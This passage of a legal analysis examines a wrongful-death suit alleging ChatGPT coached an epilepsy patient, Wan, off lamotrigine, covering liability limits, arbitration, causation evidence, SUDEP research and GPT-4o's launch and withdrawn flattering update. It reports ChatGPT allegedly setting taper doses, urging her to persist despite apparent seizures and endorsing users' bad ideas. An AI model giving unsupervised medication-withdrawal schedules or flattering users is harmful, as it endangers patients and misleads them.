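Under the January terms, users accept that they rely on ChatGPT's answers at their "sole risk". OpenAI also limits its total liability under the terms to $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. For someone paying $20 a month, the limit would be $240. The terms also rule out exemplary (punitive) damages.

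California courts are unlikely to enforce all of these terms in a case about a death. The state's Supreme Court held in *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964) that a seller can't use a contract to escape strict liability for an injury, and in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007) that a release for a recreational programme doesn't excuse gross negligence. Section 1668 of the Civil Code also bars contracts that exempt anyone from responsibility for fraud, wilful injury or violations of law, even negligent ones. OpenAI's limit on liability could therefore fail if the parents prove that the company broke the medical licensing law. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the court confirmed that section 1668 can invalidate a cap on damages for wilful injury as well as a complete release. OpenAI's limit applies only as far as the law permits. It mentions the company's affiliates, suppliers,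 licensors and distributors but not its executives, so Altman may not be able to rely on it.

The terms could help OpenAI most against the claims of ordinary negligence. A limit that Wan accepted could reduce the survival claim, because whoever brings that claim has only the rights she had. Her parents didn't accept the terms, so the $240 limit shouldn't apply to their own losses. The "sole risk" wording is more dangerous for them. In *Madison v. Superior Court* (1988), a 19-year-old drowned in a scuba class after signing a release. The appeal court held that he couldn't sign away his family's claim, but that his agreement to accept the risk still gave the defendants a complete defence to it. OpenAI's argument is much weaker, because that release was a separate document about one hazardous activity, while the "sole risk" wording is a sentence in a chatbot's general terms that doesn't mention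 death or injury.

### Arbitration

OpenAI also requires users to take disputes over its services to arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the judge and jury. Users can opt out within 30 days of creating an account or of a change to the arbitration terms taking effect. If Wan didn't opt out, OpenAI could ask the court to send the survival claim to an arbitrator. Her parents could argue that the sign-up page didn't give her clear notice of the terms, or that the terms are too one-sided to enforce. Under the terms, a court in San Francisco would decide those objections.

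The parents' own claim should stay in court because they never agreed to arbitrate. California makes an exception for medical malpractice. Its Supreme Court held in *Ruiz v. Podolsky* (2010) that a patient's arbitration agreement with his surgeon also bound his wife and children. But that decision is based on a law about licensed healthcare providers, so it shouldn't help OpenAI.

Splitting the case would keep the survival claim from a jury. That claim covers Wan's own suffering and is the family's only route to punitive damages. A California judge can sometimes refuse arbitration to avoid conflicting decisions about the same events, as happened in *Avila v. Southern California Specialty Care* (2018). OpenAI has tried to prevent such a refusal by choosing the Federal Arbitration Act to govern enforcement, and in *Victrola 89 v. Jaman Properties 8* (2020) an appeal court held that similar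 wording displaced the state rule. The request for changes to ChatGPT would probably stay in court if the judge considered it a public injunction, an order that mainly benefits the public, but under the terms it would have to wait until the arbitration ended.

OpenAI has already relied on its terms in similar suits. According to EMARKETER, it told the New York Times in response to Winters' case that its terms rule out using ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment. In its November 2025 answer in *Raine*, it cited the "sole risk" wording and argued that Adam Raine had misused the product. As reported, OpenAI did not request arbitration in either response, and it supported having one judge handle the earlier cases together. Plaintiffs in those cases could argue that it has given up its right to arbitrate by litigating in court. Wan's parents would find that harder to argue because their suit is only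 weeks old.

Another chatbot company, Character Technologies, has tried to use arbitration. A mother told a US Senate hearing in September 2025 that the company had forced her into arbitration over harm to her son and had argued that its liability was limited to $100. The company denied claiming that the limit applied to her case.

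## Whether stopping the medicine caused the death

Wan's parents must prove that OpenAI's conduct caused their daughter's death, whatever defences the company raises. They must show that ChatGPT's replies led her to taper off lamotrigine, that the taper raised her risk of dying, and that this extra risk led to her death. Her messages are good evidence of ChatGPT's influence on her. The parents will need expert witnesses for the medical questions.

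### What counts as a cause

The parents allege that lamotrigine was keeping their daughter alive, according to Law360, but they don't have to prove that to establish causation. Under California's standard jury instructions, the defendants' conduct must be a substantial factor in the harm, meaning that a reasonable person would consider it to have contributed. It must be more than a remote or trivial factor, but it can be one cause among several. Conduct generally doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened without it, so jurors would have to consider what would have happened to Wan if ChatGPT had answered her properly.

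The parents must show that their whole account of causation is more likely true than not (above 50%). If each of the three steps were 70% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all three were true would be 34%. At 80% each, it would be 51%. Jurors don't do this arithmetic, and the steps aren't independent, but it shows why OpenAI could win by raising moderate doubts about each step.

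California law also doesn't compensate people for losing a chance of survival that was below 50%. An appeal court held this in *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991), a case about a late diagnosis of lung cancer. But in *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), Washington's Supreme Court let a family sue over a delay that had allegedly cut a cancer patient's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. Washington courts developed that rule for medical malpractice, so the parents would have to persuade a judge that it covers a chatbot. That argument could be worth trying if their experts can't put the chance of survival above 50%.

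### Whether ChatGPT led her to taper

OpenAI's simplest argument is that Wan would have stopped lamotrigine anyway. 凤凰网科技 reports that she raised the idea herself, and she had already looked for ways to take less of an antidepressant. But *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she also used ChatGPT to draft messages asking her doctor for a lower dose of the antidepressant, which suggests she was willing to ask a doctor. If she had asked her specialist, Nicholas Poolos, about lamotrigine, he would have advised her to stay on it.

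It would be enough for the parents to prove that Wan would have gone back to her full dose if ChatGPT hadn't encouraged her to continue the taper, even if the taper wasn't ChatGPT's idea. She worried about it constantly and eventually asked about restarting the drug, so her mind was not made up. Dupré quotes a message urging her on: "your speech is slow, your sleep is poor, you must persevere". Wan had wanted to lower her dose to speak more fluently, but by then ChatGPT was treating slower speech as something to endure.

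A psychologist could explain how people come to rely on an adviser they think of as a friend, though jurors may understand that without much help. They will need proof that she took the doses she discussed. KIRO 7 reports that her parents allege she followed the schedule down to zero. Pharmacy records and a count of the pills left in her apartment would help confirm this.

### What a finding of SUDEP means

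Doctors diagnose sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, or SUDEP, by ruling out other causes. *Unifying the definitions of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy* (Nashef, So, Ryvlin and Tomson, 2012) defines it as the sudden death of a person with epilepsy in ordinary circumstances, where an examination of the body finds no other cause. The definition excludes drowning, injury and documented seizures lasting 30 minutes or more. A "definite" case requires an autopsy, while a "probable" case meets the other conditions without one.

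The definition doesn't require evidence of a seizure. Dupré writes that Wan died of a seizure, which is likely but goes further than the medical examiner's reported finding. That finding also doesn't explain why she might have had a fatal seizure that week. A forensic pathologist would have to explain how the examiner excluded heart disease, poisoning and other causes, and say whether there were signs of a convulsion, such as a bitten tongue.

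The best evidence of how SUDEP happens comes from hospital units that record patients' seizures. Ryvlin, Nashef, Lhatoo and colleagues studied 16 of these deaths in *Incidence and mechanisms of cardiorespiratory arrests in epilepsy monitoring units* (2013). In the ten with usable heart and breathing data, the patient had a tonic-clonic seizure, which convulses the whole body, and then their breathing failed, followed by their heart. These units often reduce patients' medicine in order to record seizures, and the researchers thought this might have contributed to the deaths.

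In *Practice guideline summary* (2017), a review for two American neurology societies, Harden, Tomson, Gloss and colleagues estimated that SUDEP kills 1.2 of every 1,000 adults with epilepsy each year. People who had three or more tonic-clonic (convulsive) seizures a year had about 15 times the odds of SUDEP as people who had none.

*Clinical risk factors in SUDEP* (Sveinsson, Andersson, Mattsson and colleagues, 2020) compared 255 people in Sweden who had died of SUDEP with 1,148 living people with epilepsy, and found an even larger difference. People who had a tonic-clonic seizure in the previous year had 27 times the odds of SUDEP, while people who had only other kinds of seizure had no clear increase. People who lived alone had five times the odds. Those who had tonic-clonic seizures and didn't share a bedroom had 67 times the odds of people with neither risk factor. Someone nearby can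 turn a person over, stimulate their breathing or call for help.

Wan apparently lived alone, since nobody found her for about two days. OpenAI can fairly say that it had nothing to do with her living alone. But if the taper caused extra convulsions, living alone would have made each of them more dangerous.

### How much the taper raised her risk

She died four weeks after the taper began. The average adult with epilepsy has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of dying of SUDEP in a four-week period, so the timing looks like more than a coincidence. But even if the taper had multiplied that risk by seven, her chance of surviving those weeks would have been better than 99.9%. Her death was improbable with or without the taper, so the experts will have to estimate how much more probable the taper made it.

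The federal appeals court for the western states, applying California law, explained the usual threshold in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a case about birth defects and a morning sickness drug. Plaintiffs who rely on population statistics alone must show that the exposure more than doubled the risk. If a drug doubles a risk, half of the injuries among people who took it would have happened anyway. For a relative risk of *R*, the share of cases due to the exposure is (*R* − 1) ÷ *R*, which is more than 50% only when *R* is above 2.

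Three pieces of research give an idea of the number for going without effective medicine:

- In *Pharmacologic treatment and SUDEP risk* (2020), Sveinsson and colleagues returned to the Swedish cases and checked medical records for notes that patients weren't taking their medicine as prescribed. Those patients had 2.75 times the odds of SUDEP.
- Faught, Duh, Weiner and colleagues followed 33,658 Americans on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, in *Nonadherence to antiepileptic drugs and increased mortality* (2008). During periods when patients had too few pills to cover their prescriptions, their risk of death from any cause was 3.3 times as high.
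- Ryvlin, Cucherat and Rheims pooled 112 randomised trials in *Risk of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy in patients given adjunctive antiepileptic treatment for refractory epilepsy* (2011). Patients in these trials still had seizures on their existing medicine and received either another drug or a placebo. The SUDEP rate was 6.9 per 1,000 person-years on placebo and 0.9 on effective doses of the added drug.

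The last column of the table assumes that going without the medicine explains the whole difference in risk.

| Research | Outcome | Relative risk | Share of cases due to going without the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sveinsson and colleagues | SUDEP | 2.75 | 64% |
| Faught and colleagues | Death from any cause | 3.3 | 70% |
| Ryvlin, Cucherat and Rheims | SUDEP | 7.7 | 87% |

All three figures are above the threshold, but OpenAI's statistician could challenge them on several grounds. The margin of error for the Swedish estimate extends down to 1.58, which would give a share of only 37%. People who skip their medicine may also drink more or have other illnesses that raise their risk. The trials avoid that problem because they assigned patients at random, but they recorded only 20 SUDEP deaths and tested adding a drug, whereas Wan stopped taking one.

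The parents also have evidence about Wan herself, so they don't have to rely on averages. She reported confusion, lost time and apparent seizures within days of starting the taper. Her father was on the phone with her in early February when the line suddenly went silent, according to *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Straits Times. Yang writes in the New York Post article *Woman, 31, dies after ChatGPT convinced her it was a good idea* that she seemed to have had a seizure. Her father could therefore give evidence of a possible seizure during the taper without relying on the chat history.

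A neurologist would have to work out what kinds of seizure she had before and after January 16. Confusion and lost time can come from seizures that never become convulsions, and the Swedish study found little extra danger in those. If the taper brought on tonic-clonic seizures she hadn't been having, her risk could have risen far more than the figures in the table suggest. If she was already having several a year on her full dose, the increase might have been smaller.

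### The level of lamotrigine in her blood

EconoTimes reports that a laboratory measured 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre after her death, against a stated range of 3 to 14. Her level was about a fifth of the lower limit, a comparison the family's lawyers also make, according to 凤凰网.

This is strong evidence that she hadn't been taking 400 milligrams a day up to her death. Drug levels can change after death as drugs move between organs and blood, so a toxicologist would want to know where in the body the sample came from and how long after death the examiner took it. But for her level to have been in the normal range when she died, it would have had to fall by almost 80% afterwards, and OpenAI would need an expert to explain how that happened.

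The result can't show whether Wan tapered over a month or went a few days without pills. Lamotrigine's half-life, the time the body takes to clear half of the drug, is about 25 hours in healthy adults who take it regularly without interacting medicines. Suppose, for illustration, that her level on her full dose was 8. If she had taken that dose until about February 8 and then stopped, her level would have fallen to 0.64 in just under four days.

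Hair keeps a rough record of the drugs a person takes as it grows. In *Variability of antiepileptic medication taking behaviour in sudden unexplained death in epilepsy* (2006), Williams, Lawthom, Dunstan and colleagues measured epilepsy drugs along strands of hair. The levels varied more in 16 people who had died of SUDEP than in living patients, which suggests that those who died had taken their medicine less regularly. If the medical examiner kept a sample of Wan's hair, it might show whether her dose had fallen over several weeks.

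A level below the range also doesn't prove that the drug had stopped working. *Antiepileptic drugs—best practice guidelines for therapeutic drug monitoring* (Patsalos et al., 2008) advises doctors to compare a patient's level with the one at which that patient did best, since some people do well at levels below the usual range. Wan's clinic may have measured her level on 400 milligrams, and the parents' toxicologist should look for that result first. The test she declined on January 29 would also have helped by showing how far her level had fallen two weeks into the taper.

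### The 25-day schedule and the drug's label

The family's main difficulty is that ChatGPT allegedly planned a schedule of about 25 days, longer than the two-week minimum on the drug's US label. The label advises cutting the dose by about half each week, so someone on 400 milligrams could take 200 for a week and 100 for the next, then stop on day 15. The parents say ChatGPT later sped up the reductions, but the schedule may still have met the two-week minimum.

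If the parents argued that the taper was too fast, OpenAI could point to the label approved by the US Food and Drug Administration and ask why a chatbot should have been more cautious than the manufacturer. The parents' neurologist could reply that the label's two weeks is only a minimum and that many doctors take months. That is true, but it would leave the jury with two experts disagreeing about how long the taper should have lasted.

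The parents have a much better argument that the wrong was helping her to stop an effective drug without supervision, and then to continue despite apparent seizures. The label's schedule is meant to reduce the danger of withdrawing the drug too quickly, but however carefully Wan reduced her dose, she would still have had epilepsy without the protection of lamotrigine once she stopped.

Stopping epilepsy medicine is risky even for patients whose seizures are much better controlled than Wan's were. *Randomised study of antiepileptic drug withdrawal in patients in remission* (Medical Research Council, 1991) reports on a British trial of 1,013 people who had had no seizures for at least two years. They were randomly assigned to continue their medicine or withdraw it slowly, over at least six months. Two years later, 78% of those who continued were still free of seizures, compared with 59% of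 those who withdrew it. Wan was still having seizures, so she would not have qualified for the trial.

*Epilepsies* (2012), a guideline from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, addressed the same group of patients. It recommended withdrawing a drug over at least two to three months under a specialist's guidance. It also recommended agreeing in advance that if seizures returned, the patient would reverse the last dose reduction and seek medical advice. The guideline, which the institute replaced in 2022, never set the legal standard in California, but it describes the safeguard Wan lacked. When she reported possible seizures, ChatGPT told her that her brain was readjusting.

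凤凰网 reports that Poolos told the New York Times he would not have advised her to stop lamotrigine, given her history. His opinion is especially useful because he knew how she had responded to the drug. It supports the claim that stopping was a mistake, but it doesn't establish that stopping killed her. To establish that, he or another neurologist would have to testify that she would probably have survived if she had stayed on her full dose. Poolos could be asked about this, because the California Supreme Court held in *Schreiber v. Estate of Kiser* (1999) that treating doctors may give opinions about causation based on what they learned while caring for a patient.

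What the parents argue also determines which alternative the jury compares with what happened to Wan. If they argue that she stopped too quickly, the alternative is a slower taper, which might have ended the same way, whereas if they argue that stopping itself caused her death, it is staying on 400 milligrams. They could also ask what would have happened if ChatGPT had told her in January, when she first reported symptoms, to call her doctor and go back to her previous dose. OpenAI would prefer to argue that Wan would otherwise have stopped suddenly on her own, because even a poor schedule might have been safer than that. It would need evidence that she had been likely to do so.

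### Her seizures on the full dose

Wan was still at risk from seizures while she took lamotrigine. Dupré reports that her medicines became less effective around 2021, and that she began having seizures almost daily and mostly stayed at home for fear of having one in public. Colliander reports that lamotrigine had reduced her seizures to a few a month. Both accounts can be right if the improvement came after 2021, but the dates need to be confirmed from her medical records.

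OpenAI can therefore argue that she might have died that February even on her full dose. The drug's label gives this argument some support. In testing before lamotrigine was approved, 20 of about 4,700 epilepsy patients who took it died suddenly without explanation. That rate, 3.5 deaths per 1,000 patient-years, was within the range the manufacturer expected for similar patients who weren't taking the drug.

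Lamotrigine could have reduced Wan's risk considerably without eliminating it. If her seizures fell from almost daily to a few a month on the drug, that improvement is evidence of the protection she stood to lose by stopping. California also holds defendants liable for the harm they cause to an unusually vulnerable person, so OpenAI couldn't avoid liability by showing that most people would have survived the same advice. Her existing risk could still reduce the damages, since her parents' losses depend partly on how long she would otherwise have lived.

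The parents' expert wouldn't have to rule out every other explanation. In *Cooper v. Takeda* (2015), a man blamed his bladder cancer on a diabetes drug, and the trial judge rejected his expert for failing to rule out other causes. The appeals court restored the $6.5 million verdict because an expert doesn't have to eliminate causes that are merely possible. But Wan already had epilepsy, which is more than a mere possibility, so the parents' neurologist would have to explain why the taper was the more likely reason she died when she did.

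Lack of sleep is another possible cause, because it can trigger seizures. OpenAI might argue that worry about her job and her right to stay in the country kept her awake. The parents could answer that her chats with ChatGPT sometimes ran late into the night, as The Straits Times reports, and that the taper may also have disturbed her sleep. A second cause wouldn't clear OpenAI if the taper was also a substantial factor.

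### Later events that could break the link

A defendant can avoid liability if a later event was so unexpected that the law treats it as a superseding cause. Under California's standard jury instructions, OpenAI would have to prove four things about another person's conduct: it came after OpenAI's, a reasonable person would consider it highly unusual, OpenAI had no reason to expect it, and it led to a different kind of harm from the one OpenAI's conduct threatened.

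*Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983) shows how difficult it can be to defeat a claim before trial by arguing that someone else's conduct was unforeseeable. A man was trapped in a roadside telephone booth when an allegedly drunk driver crashed into it. The phone companies argued that they couldn't have foreseen the driver's behaviour, but the California Supreme Court sent the case back for trial. It held that jurors could find that a car hitting a booth beside a busy road was foreseeable, whatever the driver's reason for leaving the road.

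The doctor who saw Wan on January 29 is the most obvious other person in the chain of causation, but that doctor requested the right test, and accepting a patient's refusal is hardly extraordinary. If ChatGPT advised Wan to hide the taper, OpenAI could also expect doctors to miss it. A death linked to seizures is the kind of harm that makes stopping an anti-seizure drug dangerous, so OpenAI would probably fail on the last requirement too.

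Her refusal of the test is more likely to reduce the damages through her share of fault than to break the causal link. Superseding cause is a more serious obstacle in the suicide suits, where the final act was deliberate. Nobody has reported that Wan meant to harm herself, and she was tapering because she hoped to find another job.

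## The argument that competition led OpenAI to ship a product it could not control

Even if the family proves that the taper killed Wan, its negligence claims also require showing that OpenAI was careless, and punitive damages require showing something much worse. Plaintiffs in several suits over GPT-4o have tried to do this by arguing that OpenAI released the model before it was ready because it was racing its rivals, and that it couldn't reliably control what the model told people.

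As reported, the Wan family makes a narrower argument. EconoTimes mentions only the allegation that OpenAI put engagement and user growth ahead of safeguards, which a company can do without pressure from competitors. In his published remarks, the family's lawyer, Benjamin Schenk, discusses the practice of medicine and the model's warm manner but does not mention rivals. Because AI companies compete for users, the parents could easily adopt the broader argument, especially if lawyers in the coordinated cases obtain OpenAI's internal records of the launch.

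Matthew Bergman, the family's lawyer in the Nelson suit over the overdose death of a 19-year-old student, makes the broader version of the argument most bluntly. He told the Daily Journal that OpenAI rushed the model out "with about 10 days of testing in order to beat the Gemini version", a reference to Google's AI model. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide* (2025) reports that Adam Raine's parents had already accused OpenAI of knowingly putting profit above safety at the launch.

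The argument has five premises:

1. Google and other rivals were close to OpenAI.
2. OpenAI hurried the release of GPT-4o to stay ahead of them.
3. It cut safety work to do so.
4. It knew that it could not reliably control the model's replies.
5. It released the model anyway and kept offering it.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The Los Angeles Times (2025) wrote that ChatGPT's popularity set off a race to release more powerful AI tools. The second and third premises concern the spring of 2024. The last two matter more to Wan's parents, because she began her taper 20 months after the launch.

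### The launch in May 2024

OpenAI presented GPT-4o in a livestream on May 13, 2024. The next day, Google opened its annual developer conference, where it announced new Gemini products. Raine's parents allege that OpenAI had planned a later launch and that Altman moved it up when the company learned of Google's plans.

The Raine family also alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. The Washington Post partly supported this in July 2024, when it reported that members of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, had felt pressure to rush their tests in time for the launch. One anonymous employee said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the preparedness team said they hadn't skimped on the tests, but acknowledged that the process had been intense and that they didn't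 want to repeat it. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for staff.

OpenAI described a longer process. At the launch, it said more than 70 outside experts had tried to make the model misbehave. In a fuller safety report that August, it put the number at more than 100, working in 45 languages between early March and late June. That contradicts Bergman's figure if he meant all the testing, because outside testers had started about two months before the launch. But OpenAI's dates show that some testing continued after the model's public release, partly because the company released its new voice features later. The one-week allegation probably refers to the preparedness team's final tests, so both accounts could be largely accurate.

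For comparison, OpenAI said it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer before its release in March 2023. A shorter process for GPT-4o could still have been careful, since a company learns from earlier models and can reuse its tests. The parents would need to show which checks OpenAI left out or rushed, and what those checks would have found.

That second point seriously weakens their argument. The preparedness tests covered cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, persuasion, and the model's ability to act independently. OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk overall because of its persuasiveness and a low risk in the other three categories. Even much longer tests might never have included a person with epilepsy asking how to stop taking her medicine.

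OpenAI did test GPT-4o's medical knowledge, and said in the August report that the model scored 89% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, up from 78% for its predecessor. It also cautioned that such tests measure what a model knows, not how useful it is in practice. The parents can use that caution to show that OpenAI understood the gap before millions of people had spent a year asking GPT-4o about their health. OpenAI can respond that a company hiding a danger would be less likely to publish the limits of its testing.

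Several prominent researchers left around the time of the launch. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, announced his departure on May 14. Jan Leike, who with Sutskever led the company's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned the same week and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved their team and moved its work into other groups.

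The Raine complaint links these departures to the rushed launch. The departures are undisputed but weak evidence about GPT-4o. Leike complained about a long disagreement over priorities and a shortage of computing power for his research, and he didn't mention the model's testing. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. To use Leike's criticism as proof, the parents would probably need him to testify, because his post is hearsay, a statement made outside court.

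Plaintiffs in other cases have extended the argument beyond OpenAI. The *Complaint* that opened *Raine* names up to ten unidentified investors as defendants, on the theory that they pressed OpenAI to release the model early. In a suit over a killing, the victim's family also sued Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner. Hoodline (2025) describes it as the first wrongful-death suit of this kind to name Microsoft. The family alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release even though it knew OpenAI had cut the safety tests short. Reports of the Wan suit do not mention investors or Microsoft.

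### The update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is better evidence for the fourth premise, because the company explained in detail what had gone wrong. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025, and began removing it three days later, after users complained that ChatGPT was flattering them and endorsing bad ideas.

OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding the replies it prefers. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like replies that agree with them. OpenAI said on May 2 that the change had probably weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the model's flattery. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations could make the problem worse in some cases.

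Before OpenAI released the update, automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

In this instance, OpenAI has confirmed something close to the Wan family's allegation. It gave more weight to what users liked than to a warning from its own experts, and the model became less safe. It also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. It said it would start treating behaviour problems in a model as reasons to block a release, even when users liked the new version.

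OpenAI can reasonably reply that it noticed the problem within days, withdrew the update and published an unusually frank explanation. A jury could see that as responsible conduct. OpenAI also did not say that pressure from a rival had influenced the decision, so the episode supports the allegation about user approval better than the one about a race with Google.

### The model Wan used in 2026

OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since its launch. It can therefore argue that whatever its staff did in one week of May 2024 had little to do with what ChatGPT told Wan in January 2026. The company had 20 months to find and fix anything a rushed test had missed.

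That argument may hurt OpenAI more than it helps. If the company had 20 months, it can't blame a lack of time for any remaining weakness. By January 2026 it had withdrawn one overly agreeable version of GPT-4o, acknowledged that safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and found in testing that a newer model answered health questions far better. It had also brought GPT-4o back in August 2025, after some paying subscribers threatened to cancel.

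Wan's parents would therefore do better to focus on OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-4o than on its decision to launch it. OpenAI made the later decision closer to her death and knew much more by then. The commercial pressure to keep the model came from OpenAI's own customers, and Google's conference would have little to do with it.

### What evidence of a race can prove

Competition isn't a legal wrong, and neither is launching a product the day before a rival does. California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and rushing a launch is not automatically any of these.

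OpenAI's motives hardly matter to the strict liability claims. The company could ask the judge to exclude evidence about its race with competitors from that part of the case, arguing that it would anger jurors without helping them decide whether the design was defective. The evidence is more relevant to negligence, where the jury must decide what a reasonably careful company would have done.

OpenAI is likely to argue that it tested its models about as thoroughly as its competitors did. The best-known answer to this defence is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court decision. In March 1928, two tugboats towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast sailed into a storm off New Jersey, and two barges sank. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver, and nor did most tugs on that coast. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable anyway, writing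 that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

The decision doesn't bind a California court, but the state's standard jury instructions follow the same principle. Jurors may consider industry custom, but it doesn't determine what was reasonable. If every AI company had released models after a week of final tests, OpenAI could offer that as evidence of reasonable care, though a jury could still decide that the whole industry was careless.

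The tug owners lost partly because a receiver was cheap and would have worked. Wan's parents need to point to a similar precaution. A check on replies that set doses of prescription drugs is a better candidate than a longer test in 2024, because nobody knows what the longer test would have found. The parents could also give Wan's messages to rival chatbots from early 2026, if those models are still available. A refusal from one would show that the precaution was practical at the time.

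Hand later expressed the idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Juries don't calculate this, but it helps show why competition is a poor excuse. If OpenAI had delayed a launch and lost customers to Google, much of OpenAI's loss would have been Google's gain. A delay would also have kept useful features from the public, and OpenAI could fairly count that as part of the burden.

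OpenAI didn't need its rivals' agreement to check GPT-4o's dosing advice or to leave the model retired. It might still argue that no company can slow down alone without losing to less careful rivals. Agreeing to slow down together carries a legal risk. In September 2026 a plaintiff accused OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, at the expense of paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Two months later, four nonprofit groups sued OpenAI and four other AI developers for the opposite reason, alleging that the developers had lost control of their AI agents, according to Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

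### The comparison with the Ford Pinto

Evidence of a race could also support punitive damages if it helped to show conscious disregard for safety. *Grimshaw v. Ford* is the natural comparison, because the appeal court called the Pinto "a rush project". Ford wanted a small, cheap car quickly, and based the engineering on the styling more than usual. Engineers put the fuel tank behind the rear axle, where it was vulnerable in a rear-end collision.

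But the punitive damages against Ford were based on more than haste. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the tank could leak or rupture at fairly low speeds. Its engineers had identified repairs, including a set costing $15.30 per car that would have protected the tank in a much faster crash. The court found evidence that managers knew about the test results and the repairs, and went ahead with production to save money. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge reduced to $3.5 million.

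Wan's parents would need similar evidence about GPT-4o: a test that revealed the danger, a practical repair, and a senior person who knew of both and rejected the repair. The April 2025 episode comes closest, since expert testers had expressed concern and OpenAI released the update anyway. But a feeling that the model was slightly off is much vaguer evidence than a ruptured fuel tank. OpenAI also reversed its decision within days, whereas Ford left the Pinto's tank as it was.

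The allegation in the Nelson suit could be more damaging. PPC Land (2026) reports that Nelson's family accuses OpenAI of deliberately removing safety measures from GPT-4o to increase engagement. If internal records confirmed that, Wan's parents could argue that OpenAI had a working safeguard against dangerous advice about drugs and removed it. They would have to show that the safeguard covered prescription medicines as well as the recreational drugs Nelson asked about.

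The legal standard has also become harder to meet since *Grimshaw*. Grimshaw's lawyers only had to show that malice was more likely than not. In 1987 California began to require clear and convincing evidence and added the word "despicable" to the definition of malice based on conscious disregard.

### Whether OpenAI could have imposed a firm rule

The broader argument creates a problem for the family's claim that OpenAI should have had a firm rule on medical advice, comparable to what IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026) calls the "hard limit" on copyright. If OpenAI couldn't control GPT-4o, it is hard to see how it could have enforced such a rule.

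OpenAI's lawyers could argue that if the model was uncontrollable, a rule would not have stopped it from giving Wan the same advice, and that if it was controllable, OpenAI did not release a product it couldn't control. California lets plaintiffs plead inconsistent theories at the start of a case, but the family would eventually have to give the jury one believable account.

The two claims can both be true because they concern different kinds of control. OpenAI can't predict every reply a language model will write, and training it to follow a rule only makes violations less common. But a company can build controls outside the model, such as a filter that blocks withdrawal schedules before the user sees them. OpenAI could also have limited GPT-4o to certain uses or stopped offering it.

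Raine's parents make this argument about self-harm. They allege that OpenAI could already identify and stop dangerous conversations and used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. If they are right, OpenAI's trouble controlling the model made controls outside the model more necessary, and the company chose where to use them.

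An outside control wouldn't have to be very reliable to interrupt a taper that lasted weeks. Suppose ChatGPT sends ten replies that each set a new dose, and a filter has an independent 50% chance of catching each one. The chance that all ten get through is 1 in 1,024. One blocked reply might not have changed Wan's mind, but it could have led her to call a pharmacist or doctor.

The example works only if the filter's mistakes are independent of one another. Wan wrote in Chinese, and a filter that worked badly in Chinese might have missed all ten replies for the same reason. OpenAI's experts would probably make this point, and the parents would need test results to answer it.

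The family could use OpenAI's inability to control every reply to argue that the company was negligent to offer the model without other protection. The firm rule is more useful for punitive damages, because a practical safeguard that executives knowingly rejected would resemble the Pinto's $15.30 repair. A company that had tried everything available and failed would look much less malicious.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

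Assembly Bill 316 prevents OpenAI from answering the argument about control by blaming ChatGPT. The bill covers defendants who developed, modified, or used an AI system.

OpenAI therefore can't escape liability by saying that nobody at the company wrote or approved the taper schedule. But the law still lets the company argue that Wan would have stopped her medicine anyway, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that she or someone else shares the blame. The law also doesn't create a new claim or presume that an AI developer was careless, so her parents still have to prove every element of their case.

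Courts will have difficulty with arguments that fall between the forbidden defence and the permitted ones. OpenAI might argue that it trained GPT-4o to leave medical decisions to doctors and that the model departed from this training in a way no reasonable test would have predicted. That is partly an argument about foreseeability, which the law allows, but it also comes close to blaming the model for acting on its own. A judge could let OpenAI's experts describe its test results but forbid its lawyers to tell the jury that the model, not the company, was responsible.

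The premise that OpenAI couldn't reliably control the model helps the parents show that the harm was foreseeable. OpenAI may not have foreseen the particular schedule that ChatGPT wrote for Wan, but California courts generally consider whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, and an injury from bad advice about a medicine is easy to foresee.

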